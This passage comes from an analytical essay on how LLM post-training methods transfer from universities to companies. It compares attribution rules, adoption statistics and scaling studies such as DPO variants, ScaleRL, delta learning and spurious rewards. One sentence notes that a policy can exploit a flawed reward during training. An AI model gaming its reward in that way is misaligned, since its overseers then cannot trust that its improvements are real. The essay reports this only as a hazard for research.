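STaR becomes mixed under the resource rule because Google provided the chips. Even so, Zelikman and colleagues had to cap the number of training steps on school word problems because training would otherwise have taken too long. Self-Instruct also ran on a company's machines, but its team paid OpenAI as an ordinary customer, so it seems fair to count that computing as the team's own.

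DPO counts as academic under all three rules only if the resource rule is applied leniently. Rafailov and colleagues relied on companies' preference data, and for summarization they started from a fine-tuned model that CarperAI had released. If the rule also required the data to come from universities, DPO would count as mixed, and Self-Instruct would be the only method still academic under all three rules.

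The totals also depend on which methods are counted. If STaR and process supervision are left out, because there is little evidence that any company trained a released model with either as published, the university totals are five, two and two out of eight. Adding TRPO and DAgger, university methods that later work built on, to the full list of ten gives eight, five and four out of twelve. The choice of paper to represent a method matters too. Process supervision would count as academic under the byline rule if it were dated from the step-aware verifier by Peking University and Microsoft. The gap between the byline rule and the resource rule is large in every version.

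### University share and adoption rate

People who discuss transfer often confuse the university share (the proportion of adopted methods that came from universities) with the adoption rate (the proportion of university methods that were adopted). A list of successes such as DPO is evidence about the university share, but a student who wants to know how likely her own method is to be used needs the adoption rate.

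Suppose universities publish 300 methods and companies adopt 6 of them, or 2%. Companies also try 100 methods of their own, publish the 10 that worked and adopt 9 of those, which is 90% of the methods they published but 9% of the methods they tried.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University share of adopted methods | 6 / (6 + 9) | 40% |
| Adoption rate of university papers | 6 / 300 | 2% |
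| Adoption rate of company papers | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Adoption rate of company attempts | 9 / 100 | 9% |

All four results are correct. A defender of universities could quote the 40%, and a critic could compare the 2% with the 90%. The critic's comparison is unfair because it leaves out 90 company failures. Comparing 2% with 9% is better but still not quite fair, because universities abandon ideas too. If they had tried 600 methods to get their 300 papers, their rate per attempt would be 1%.

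The university share can be high despite a low adoption rate because universities publish so much. If $N_U$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of university and company methods, and $a_U$ and $a_C$ their adoption rates, then

$$\frac{\text{university adoptions}}{\text{company adoptions}} = \frac{N_U}{N_C} \times \frac{a_U}{a_C}.$$

In the example, using company attempts, this is $6/9 = 3 \times (2\%/9\%)$. Universities start with three times as many methods, which makes up for much of their lower rate. Working out the relative adoption rates therefore requires knowing how many methods each side produced, as well as the university share.

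Even the correct adoption rate doesn't measure transfer. Some of the 294 unadopted methods may have failed on large models, but others may never have been tested on them, or may have served a purpose that no company shared. Suppose that companies tested only 20 of the 300 methods at scale and adopted the 6 that worked. Then 30% of the tested methods transferred, but the adoption rate is still 2%. The adoption rate would be low mostly because companies ignored academic papers, not because the papers were wrong.

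### How each error changes the estimate

Suppose an observer tries to estimate the true figures in this example, a university share of 40% and a university adoption rate of 2%, and makes one mistake at a time. The sizes of the mistakes are also invented, so only their directions matter.

| Source of error | The observer's mistake | Estimated university share | Estimated university adoption rate |
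|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | Counts three company methods as academic | 60% | 3.0% |
| Shared authors | Counts two company-led joint methods as academic | 53% | 2.6% |
| Researchers changing employer | Credits two university methods to their inventors' new employers | 27% | 1.3% |
| Looking only at adopted methods | Ignores the 294 university methods that nobody adopted | 40% | Unknown |
| Publishing after success | Ignores the 90 company failures | 40% | 2.0%, but companies seem to have 90% instead of 9% |
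| Secrecy about in-house methods | Misses four company methods in use | 55% | 2.0% |
| Secrecy about borrowed methods | Misses two university methods in use | 31% | 1.3% |
| Unpublished parallel discovery | Credits universities with two methods that companies had found for themselves | 53% | 2.7% |

Mislabelling in this direction makes universities look better. It raises the adoption rate from 6 out of 300 to 9 out of 303, which is only about one percentage point but a relative increase of about half. The university share also rises by half. The opposite mistake is possible too. Someone who knew DPO only from Llama 3 might take it for a Meta method.

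Whether shared authorship favors universities or companies depends on the rule used to classify papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) found that AI papers from 2025 with both university and company authors had 7.0 authors on average, while university-only papers had 4.8. A larger team is more likely to include someone with a university post, so the byline rule will tend to favor universities more as teams grow. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite rule and counted a paper as industrial if even one author listed a company, which would put GRPO, STaR and on-policy distillation on the company side.

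The company-funded comparisons in DPO's first tests probably resembled the data Meta later collected for Llama 3. DPO still counts as a successful transfer, but its success at Meta is weaker evidence that methods will transfer when a university has tested them only on data it could afford to collect. Estimates that ignore this overstate how well purely academic experiments transfer.

When researchers change employer, credit usually moves towards companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the share of new AI doctoral graduates who entered industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share who entered academia fell by about half. If a student works out most of an idea at a university but publishes it from a company, the company gets the credit. The same happens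 when a database records the current employer of an author who has since moved to a company. Both cases understate what universities contribute.

But these moves can also make transfer look easier than it is. A paper rarely contains everything its authors know about making a method work, and an inventor who joins a company brings the unpublished knowledge along. If the company then succeeds, that may not show that a team with only the paper could have done the same.

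Looking only at adopted methods hides the failures. In the example, universities would account for 40% of adopted methods whether they had published 300 methods or 3,000, but their adoption rate would be 2% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Most lists of academic successes have this weakness.

Publishing after success makes companies look more reliable than they are. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may publish mainly when their code and data no longer give them an advantage, or when publication helps their reputation. They say this could explain why the share of conference papers with a company author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and why the remaining company papers have tended to document their code, data and experiments more fully than academic ones. The difference in documentation is not strong evidence by itself, because across 2014 to 2024 it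 was small enough to be due to chance. Universities also select their results, but a student who needs a publication has more reason than a company to submit a modest result. The university denominator would then include more methods that nobody was likely to adopt.

According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the code, models and methodology behind most leading AI systems were broadly available before 2020, and developers have since become more selective about what they disclose. This secrecy can make universities seem responsible for too much of current practice when a company hides methods it invented, or for too little when it hides its use of a published academic method. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

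Contracts can also keep research secret. *Position* (Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov, 2026) describes a university team that wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of real negotiations from an online marketplace. The first draft of the contract would have given the company ownership of all results and methodologies. Lawyers exchanged dozens of versions over several months. The final agreement let the researchers publish equations, architectures and untrained models, but any model trained on the company's data stayed private. The company also had 30 days to review a paper and could delay it by up to 90 days if it contained something patentable.

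Bergemann and colleagues recommend this arrangement as a standard contract. They call the private models "post-training artifacts", but they mean anything already trained on company data, including a pretrained model. The arrangement is sensible for both parties, and it prevents the company from suppressing the science. But outsiders could read about a method without being able to examine the model on which it worked, and would then tend to underestimate how often joint research succeeds on real company data. The argument draws on a single negotiation, so it can't show how common the problem is.

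When a company discovers a method independently but doesn't publish it, universities get too much credit for influence. For instance, a later OpenAI model trained with a loop like STaR's could be based more on the company's own theorem prover than on Stanford's work. The model would still be evidence about transfer, because if a company independently finds that a method works on a large model, the university's small-scale result held up, whether or not anyone at the company read the paper. Estimates of transfer should therefore include such cases, even though estimates of influence should exclude them.

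Parallel discovery has probably become more likely as university and company research have grown closer. Zhao and colleagues compared academic and company papers on natural language processing from 2000 to 2022, looking at their text and the methods, tools and datasets they mentioned. The two groups of papers became more alike, especially after major technical changes. Research groups that work on the same problems with the same tools will sometimes reach the same answer, though the study did not measure parallel discovery.

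### What authorship studies can supply

Bibliometric studies, which count papers and analyse their authors, are the obvious source for the missing $N_U$ and $N_C$. Maganur and Kejriwal's is the most useful here because it separates university-only, company-only and joint papers. They collected about 127,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 in the artificial intelligence category of arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before peer review. They used a language model to sort the papers by their authors' affiliations and, where these were unclear, their email addresses. The model was right on 93% of the 100 papers they checked by hand.

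For 2025, the model could not classify 16,462 of the 44,832 papers. The researchers inspected 50 of these, found that 62% were university-only, 8% company-only and 30% joint, and divided the rest in the same proportions:

| Papers from 2025 | Classified directly | After dividing the unknown papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University only | 18,335 | 28,541 | 64% |
| Company only | 2,594 | 3,911 | 9% |
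| Joint | 7,441 | 12,380 | 28% |
| Unknown | 16,462 | 0 | 0% |

With a sample of only 50, sampling error alone could move the university-only share by about 5 percentage points either way. The proportions were similar in earlier years, though, when university-only papers made up 64% to 68% of the total.

As with the ten methods, the universities' share depends on how joint papers are counted. Under the byline rule, universities produced 91% of the 2025 papers. If a single company author makes a paper industrial, as in Coakley and colleagues' study, the figure drops to 64%. Non-profit institutes have no category of their own, so a paper from Ai2 has to be put in one that doesn't fit.

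Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the number of joint papers with the number that would appear if authors formed teams at random. If a fraction $p$ of authors work at universities and the rest at companies, a random team of $k$ people includes both kinds with probability

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and five authors, for example, the expected share of joint papers is about 67%. If only 20% were actually joint, the ratio of actual to expected would be 0.30. The researchers' monthly ratios were mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after they divided the unknown papers. The researchers suggest that unequal access to computing may be discouraging collaboration. That may be so, but random mixing is an unrealistic standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues and supervisors, so two neighbouring universities would probably also write far fewer joint papers than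 it predicts.

An older sample has a much lower proportion of joint work. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two broad AI conferences, and found that only 1,919, or about 9%, were joint. Since shortly after 2010, roughly 80% of the joint papers have had a first author from a university, which the researchers interpret as academic leadership of these collaborations.

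If the first author is the lead author, the employer rule would therefore give most joint papers to universities. This could mislead, as with GRPO, whose first author was one of the interns. A first author's affiliation doesn't show where a student spent the summer, who chose the problem or whose processors ran the experiments. Abstracts don't help much either. When Yamauchi and Katsurai trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors, it was right only 61% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right about half the time.

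Funding statements come closer to the resource rule. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The share acknowledging company funding peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

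Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures for company involvement as a minimum and note that they are lower than those from studies of affiliations. Company researchers have little reason to acknowledge their own employer for salaries and processors, so a paper like the one on PPO could easily appear to have no industrial funding. The sample also excludes NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, because the database did not cover it. These counts can show that a company supported a university project, but they are a poor measure of how much research companies paid for in total.

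Citations are much easier to observe than adoption, but a paper can attract them because its authors are famous or its subject is popular, and researchers can cite a method without using it to train a model. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Using citations to measure adoption would probably favor companies for reasons that have little to do with transfer.

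Studies limited to language models are more relevant but still broad. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts papers about large language models at 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. Companies such as Google and Microsoft published the most at first, but by 2024 several universities, including Tsinghua, had moved to the top. The ranking compares individual institutions, so it doesn't give either sector's total. A few large companies could hold the first places while hundreds of universities together published far more.

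The same study found that annual output grew from 503 papers in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. Such growth can lower the adoption rate even if the methods are as good as before, because a company training a model needs only a few post-training methods, however many papers appear. If the number of university methods rises fourteenfold and adoptions only double, the adoption rate falls by six-sevenths.

None of these studies counts post-training papers by sector or records whether anyone adopted a method. AI papers in general may be a poor guide to post-training, because companies do not spread their work evenly across the field. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites research showing that industrial and joint work increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods. If post-training is one of them, companies will produce a larger share of its papers than of AI papers in general.

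A rough calculation with the ten methods shows how little the base rates can settle. Sorted in the same way as the preprints, three of the ten came from universities without a company author (Self-Instruct, DPO and RLVR, counting Ai2 as academic), four came from companies alone and three were joint. University-only papers outnumbered company-only papers by 7.3 to 1 in 2025. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

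$$\frac{a_U}{a_C} = \frac{3/4}{7.3} \approx 0.10.$$

On these figures, a company-only paper would be about ten times as likely as a university-only paper to produce a famous method. Leaving out PPO, because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, reduces this to about seven times. But if companies published only one in ten of their attempts and universities published all of theirs, both would have the same success rate per attempt. No public source gives the real proportions. A better estimate would require a list of post-training methods, including companies' unpublished attempts, that someone had drawn up before knowing which ones succeeded.

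## Whether origin or scale of testing predicts what holds up

Company papers seem more likely than university papers to produce a famous post-training method, but this doesn't show that company results are more reliable. Companies also run larger tests, and the size of the test may be what matters. In this invented example, origin makes no difference among tests of the same size:

| Size of test | University methods | Of which held up | Company methods | Of which held up |
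|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Large | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Total | 110 | 26 (24%) | 110 | 58 (53%) |

In this hypothetical example, companies look more than twice as reliable overall, but only because most of their tests were large. Nobody seems to have collected real figures of this kind, but several researchers have run the same methods at different scales, which gives some idea of the effect of scale alone.

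### The same algorithms at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared post-training algorithms in about 240 training runs. All the runs used the same code and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training problems and the main test both came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 of its variants, running each method five times. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. With 19 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false success even if no variant is better. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, which is called the Bonferroni correction. After this correction, no variant beat DPO, and only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points lower.

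This is good evidence against large, dependable gains from changing the loss, but weak evidence against modest ones. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and still failed the corrected test, because DPO's own scores varied so much between runs. Li writes that five runs per variant gave an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which is hard to believe when a four-point difference was not enough. According to the same paper, 12 of the 20 methods ended all five runs with identical training losses. That doesn't fit the spread in their scores, and it leaves some doubt about how many of the runs were independent.

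The comparison across sizes produced the more striking result. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, looser marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | Not reported |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
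| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO went from worst of these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, while SFT went from best to worst. A laboratory that could afford to test only the smaller model would have rejected SimPO and recommended SFT.

The last column makes the reversal much less impressive. The main scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format, while the looser marking counts an answer found anywhere in the response. Under the looser marking, DPO comes first at 7 billion parameters and SimPO fourth, so SimPO's lead depends on how answers are extracted from the responses.

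Formatting also explains the dip at 3 billion parameters. Before any further training, that model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under looser marking, so it usually got the answer right but wrote it in the wrong form. Training lowered its score under looser marking, to 44.3% after SFT and 40.6% after SimPO in the original runs. The strict scores at this size are therefore weak evidence of which algorithm teaches arithmetic best.

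The results at 7 billion parameters call for caution for other reasons too. Li did not have the resources to train the whole model and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but it could have mattered more at 7 billion. A software fault also fed the data in the same order in every supposedly independent run. Li found the fault and repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. SimPO led DPO by two points at 7 billion, which is small enough to be chance on a test of 1,319 questions.

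The paper has one author and one main test, and each variant used default settings rather than ones tuned for it. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K finished within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, at 1.5 billion parameters. A GSM8K ranking may therefore not hold for other mathematics, let alone for writing or programming.

Still, origin doesn't help explain these results. SimPO, which came from two universities, changed rank between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its origin was the same at both sizes, so the change must come from model size, scoring, chance or some mixture of the three. Company methods didn't do better as a group either. Under the looser scoring at 7 billion parameters, Stanford's DPO ranked first and Google DeepMind's IPO second.

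### Predicting a long run from its early part

Scale can mean the amount of training as well as the size of the model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model and varied how long they trained it. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, while Li's whole project took about 235, on an older GPU.

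They fitted each run's results on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems to an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the share of correct answers after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the score the run approaches with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. A method can be efficient, with a low $C_{\text{mid}}$ or a high $B$, and still have a low ceiling.

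Two of their fitted curves show why this matters for small tests. One run used a batch size of 768 and the other 2,048. Putting their published values into the formula gives the share of its eventual gain that each run had made at different points:

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70% | 15% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% |
| 50,000 | Over 99% | 93% |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 98% |
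| **Ceiling, $A$** | **0.610** | **0.645** |

The smaller batch performs much better at 4,000 GPU-hours, so a team that stopped there would choose it, but the larger batch performs better with enough training. Their ceilings differ by 0.035, more than the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues treat as the margin of error after running one recipe three times.

To address this, they propose comparing fitted curves instead of scores at the end of a short run. In the main demonstration, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. This is useful but less remarkable than it sounds, since on the fitted curve the run had already made 93% of its gain by the halfway point. Forecasts from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours also worked for the more stable recipes.

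The method is still expensive for a university. Khatri and colleagues normally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run out of the fit because early training was too irregular, and those hours alone were more than six times Li's entire compute budget.

They also ran their own versions of four published recipes on the 8-billion-parameter model: DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, the Magistral recipe from the French company Mistral, and MiniMax's recipe for its M1 model. Companies developed all four, DAPO jointly with universities. The recipes reached different ceilings, all below the 0.61 of ScaleRL, the researchers' own combination of existing techniques. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as too many responses hit the length limit. The original developers might have got better results from their own recipes, and the researchers simplified DAPO. Still, the differences among the four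 suggest that a company origin doesn't guarantee that a method will keep its advantage.

Companies can also have trouble reusing one another's published settings. The very narrow clipping range in Alibaba's GSPO paper did not work well on Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, but a range roughly ten times as wide did. Even then, some GSPO runs collapsed, and restarting them from an earlier point did not help on a larger model.

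One of the largest effects came from numerical precision, not the choice of algorithm. Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. PPO and its descendants divide one probability by the other, so the discrepancy directly affects the training signal. MiniMax had traced much of the problem to the model's output layer and calculated that layer in 32-bit precision. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to an early version of their recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

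Removing the fix from the finished recipe made little difference at 8 billion parameters, though it did hurt a larger model. Switching the loss function back to DAPO's also left the ceiling about the same and mainly reduced efficiency. A component's value therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. A paper may report a real gain from adding one improvement to a weak baseline, but most of that gain can disappear in a better recipe, whatever the scale of the test.

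The study is itself hard to classify, because it counts as academic under the byline rule but as Meta's under the resource rule. Its first author lists the University of Texas at Austin, and other authors list University College London, Berkeley and Harvard. But according to a note, six of the nine authors did the work at Meta.

### Delta learning in a full training pipeline

Delta learning moved from a research paper into a released family of models within five months. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington, Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that the difference between the two responses in a preference pair (the delta) can be enough to improve a model, even if both responses are poor. Developers usually want training examples that are better than what the model already writes.

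The first test used something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO had pushed the model toward more headings, far beyond the three in the preferred responses. This effect is helpful if researchers want more of whatever distinguishes the preferred responses, and harmful if that difference is an accident of the data.

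In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started with the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They trained it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without checking which response was better. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which was built with much larger models and about $10,000 worth of judgments from GPT-4o, had given 63.0. But training the Tülu model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse.

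In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the idea in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning their reasoning model on more text from Qwen3 32B made it worse, so they paired those responses with ones from a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters and trained on the contrast between the two.

The Olmo team made several changes:

- The preferred responses now came from a strong model, so the recipe no longer depended on the most surprising claim in the original paper, that weak responses are enough.
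- Both responses included long written-out reasoning. Experiments with such data were expensive, so the team used shorter responses to narrow the choice to three mixtures of prompts. They then generated long reasoning for those three and kept the mixture that worked best.
- More data was not always better. The team had to test different dataset sizes and stop training early.
- They filtered the preferred responses by topic and removed ones that named another company's model as the speaker, but left the rejected responses alone, since a bad response could still provide a useful contrast.
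- For the version that answers without long reasoning, they added pairs ranked by a language model, conversations with several turns, and controls on length to keep responses concise.

In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO on these pairs improved 11 of 17 scores. Scores rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench and from 69.6 to 74.6 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH and from 77.9 to 75.9 on a test of following precise instructions, though later reinforcement learning more than recovered both losses. Delta learning was useful in a full pipeline, though it was adjusted and was only one of several stages. Geng and Ivison also worked on Olmo 3, so the team did not have to rely on the paper alone.

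Outsiders have had more mixed results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), from two companies and the University of Trento, started with a preference dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a language model. It replaced them with responses from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. On a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Single-pair data also did worse than the original data on models from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters.

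Their explanation is the heading experiment in another form. If one model always writes the preferred response, its habits of style become a clue to which response is preferred. Suppose a program sees only whether each response has some feature, such as bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither have it. Curci and colleagues show that it picks the preferred response with probability

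$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of responses with that feature from the two models. (If the share is higher among rejected responses, the program bets against the feature.) If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, the program is right 75% of the time without reading a word of the content. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in habits stays the same.

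The effect was easy to see in the lengths of the responses. When Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters wrote them, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. Using nine models instead of two, still with no judge, improved the average score for three of the four student models, but the gains stayed well below those from judged data. The researchers did not remove the style clues directly, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

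*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) raises similar doubts about what a model learns from a pair. It describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical responses in all four combinations of right and wrong. Every combination raised the average score slightly, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when both answers were wrong or a wrong answer was preferred to a right one. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a case where the method failed. Preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

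Curci and colleagues did not rerun the original combination of models, so their results don't show that the original result was wrong. But both groups trained students of up to 8 billion parameters and reached opposite conclusions about data from a single pair, so the size of the test can't explain the disagreement. The choice of prompts, student and models used to write the pairs probably can explain it. A result from several model families is a better guide to what will happen elsewhere than a result from one family, even if the largest model is the same size.

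### Evidence from pretraining

Researchers have studied how scale relates to new methods more thoroughly in pretraining than in post-training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. Many techniques in very large models therefore began with experiments that a well-equipped university could run. But this list, like lists of successful post-training methods, leaves out methods that looked equally good in small tests and then failed.

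*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to distrust small tests. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, important innovations from that period accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, a recurrent network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Most of the other innovations tested at different scales had advantages that grew little as computing increased.

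A small test could easily miss such a method. Suppose a method is 1.5 times as efficient as its rival in a university's experiment, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. In a run that uses 10,000 times as much computing, it is 24 times as efficient. A second method that is always twice as efficient as the rival would look better in the university's experiment but be far less valuable to a company working at the larger scale.

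These findings may not carry over to post-training. Pretraining researchers mostly measure one quantity, the error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as computing power increases. Post-training researchers rely on benchmarks, where a change in how answers are scored can alter the ranking of methods, as it did with SimPO. They also start from a model that someone else trained, so how well a method appears to work depends partly on what that model learned earlier. And a policy can exploit a flawed reward, in which case more training makes its responses worse.

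Even the shape of the curve may differ from pretraining, where researchers usually fit a power law. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of their longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. A sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 0.645, which was about right.

### What origin adds to the size of the test

If small tests were worthless, few of the best-known post-training methods would have survived. Most of them began with small tests, whoever ran them:

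| Method | Where it came from | Scale of the original tests | Later use | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | OpenAI | Networks with two layers of 64 units | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Added KL penalty and pretraining term |
| STaR's training loop | Stanford | 6 billion parameters | Google's PaLM 2, in research | Google dropped rationalization |
| DPO | Stanford | Up to 6 billion | Llama 3, 405 billion | Meta altered the loss and collected new comparisons each round |
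| GRPO | DeepSeek | 7 billion | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | Others revised the clipping and averaging |
| Delta learning | University of Washington, Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon | 8 billion | Olmo 3, 32 billion | Ai2 used stronger responses and stopped early |

The central idea of each method, whether it came from a university or a company, still worked at a much larger scale, though later users changed the details. The table also leaves out failures, but it does show that a company's first test of a method isn't necessarily large and that a method from a university can still work on a bigger model.

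Origin could still matter for reasons that papers leave out. A company may have tried a method on a much larger private model before publishing, or its engineers may have tuned it for months. University researchers may have had to use whatever model fitted on their hardware. In those cases a company name is indirect evidence of better testing, but it adds little once a paper reports the size and length of its runs, the number of model families, the strength of the baseline and whether anyone repeated the result.

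On the present evidence, a reader who knows those things should give origin very little weight. This is a judgment, not a measured result. Testing it properly would require a good number of university methods that had gone through large, independent trials, and such trials are rare. Khatri and colleagues write that progress in reinforcement learning currently depends on large experiments that sideline most of the academic community, and they needed Meta's help to run their own.

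## What universities have contributed that companies did not

Knowing where a method came from may not help much in predicting whether it will prove reliable, but universities could still matter because they do research that companies would skip or keep private. In post-training, the plausible examples are audits of claimed gains, public tests, shared software and simpler methods.

A contribution counts as distinctive here if universities did it first or did most of it, and if companies had less reason to do it or publish it. The first condition alone would include any idea that a university published a few months before a company did. The second is a judgement about motives, which nobody can measure, so it helps to check whether any company did the same thing. A single example shows that companies sometimes have enough reason to do such work, but it doesn't refute the claim that universities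 did most of it.

### Audits of claimed gains

After DeepSeek-R1 appeared, many researchers reported gains from RLVR, often on Alibaba's open Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of these gains comes from the reward. Its lead author is Rulin Shao, not the Zhihong Shao who led the GRPO paper. Twelve of the 14 authors listed the University of Washington, and others came from Ai2 and Berkeley. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, a co-author, credits the university's graduate students and calls his own part small.

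They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, changing only the rule for giving a reward. The model began with 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
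| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding math answers at random produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. The effect depended on the model. Ai2's OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers, and spurious rewards like these generally failed on Meta's Llama models too.

The Washington group traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8%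 to 15.2%.

The advantages from random rewards cancel out on average, so they should not push the policy in any particular direction. Rulin Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clip was the reason such rewards still favored some habits, and their February 2026 revision made this the main explanation. As in PPO, the clip blocks upward pushes on a token's probability above an upper limit, leaving only downward ones, and does the reverse below a lower limit. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.9 and the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times that. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip can only bias this token upward, when its probability falls below 0.72. An unlikely token can reach either limit. Over many updates, the clip therefore favors what the model already tended to write.

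When the researchers turned off clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain within 650 steps. DeepSeek's original GRPO experiments should not have had this clipping bias, because DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch.

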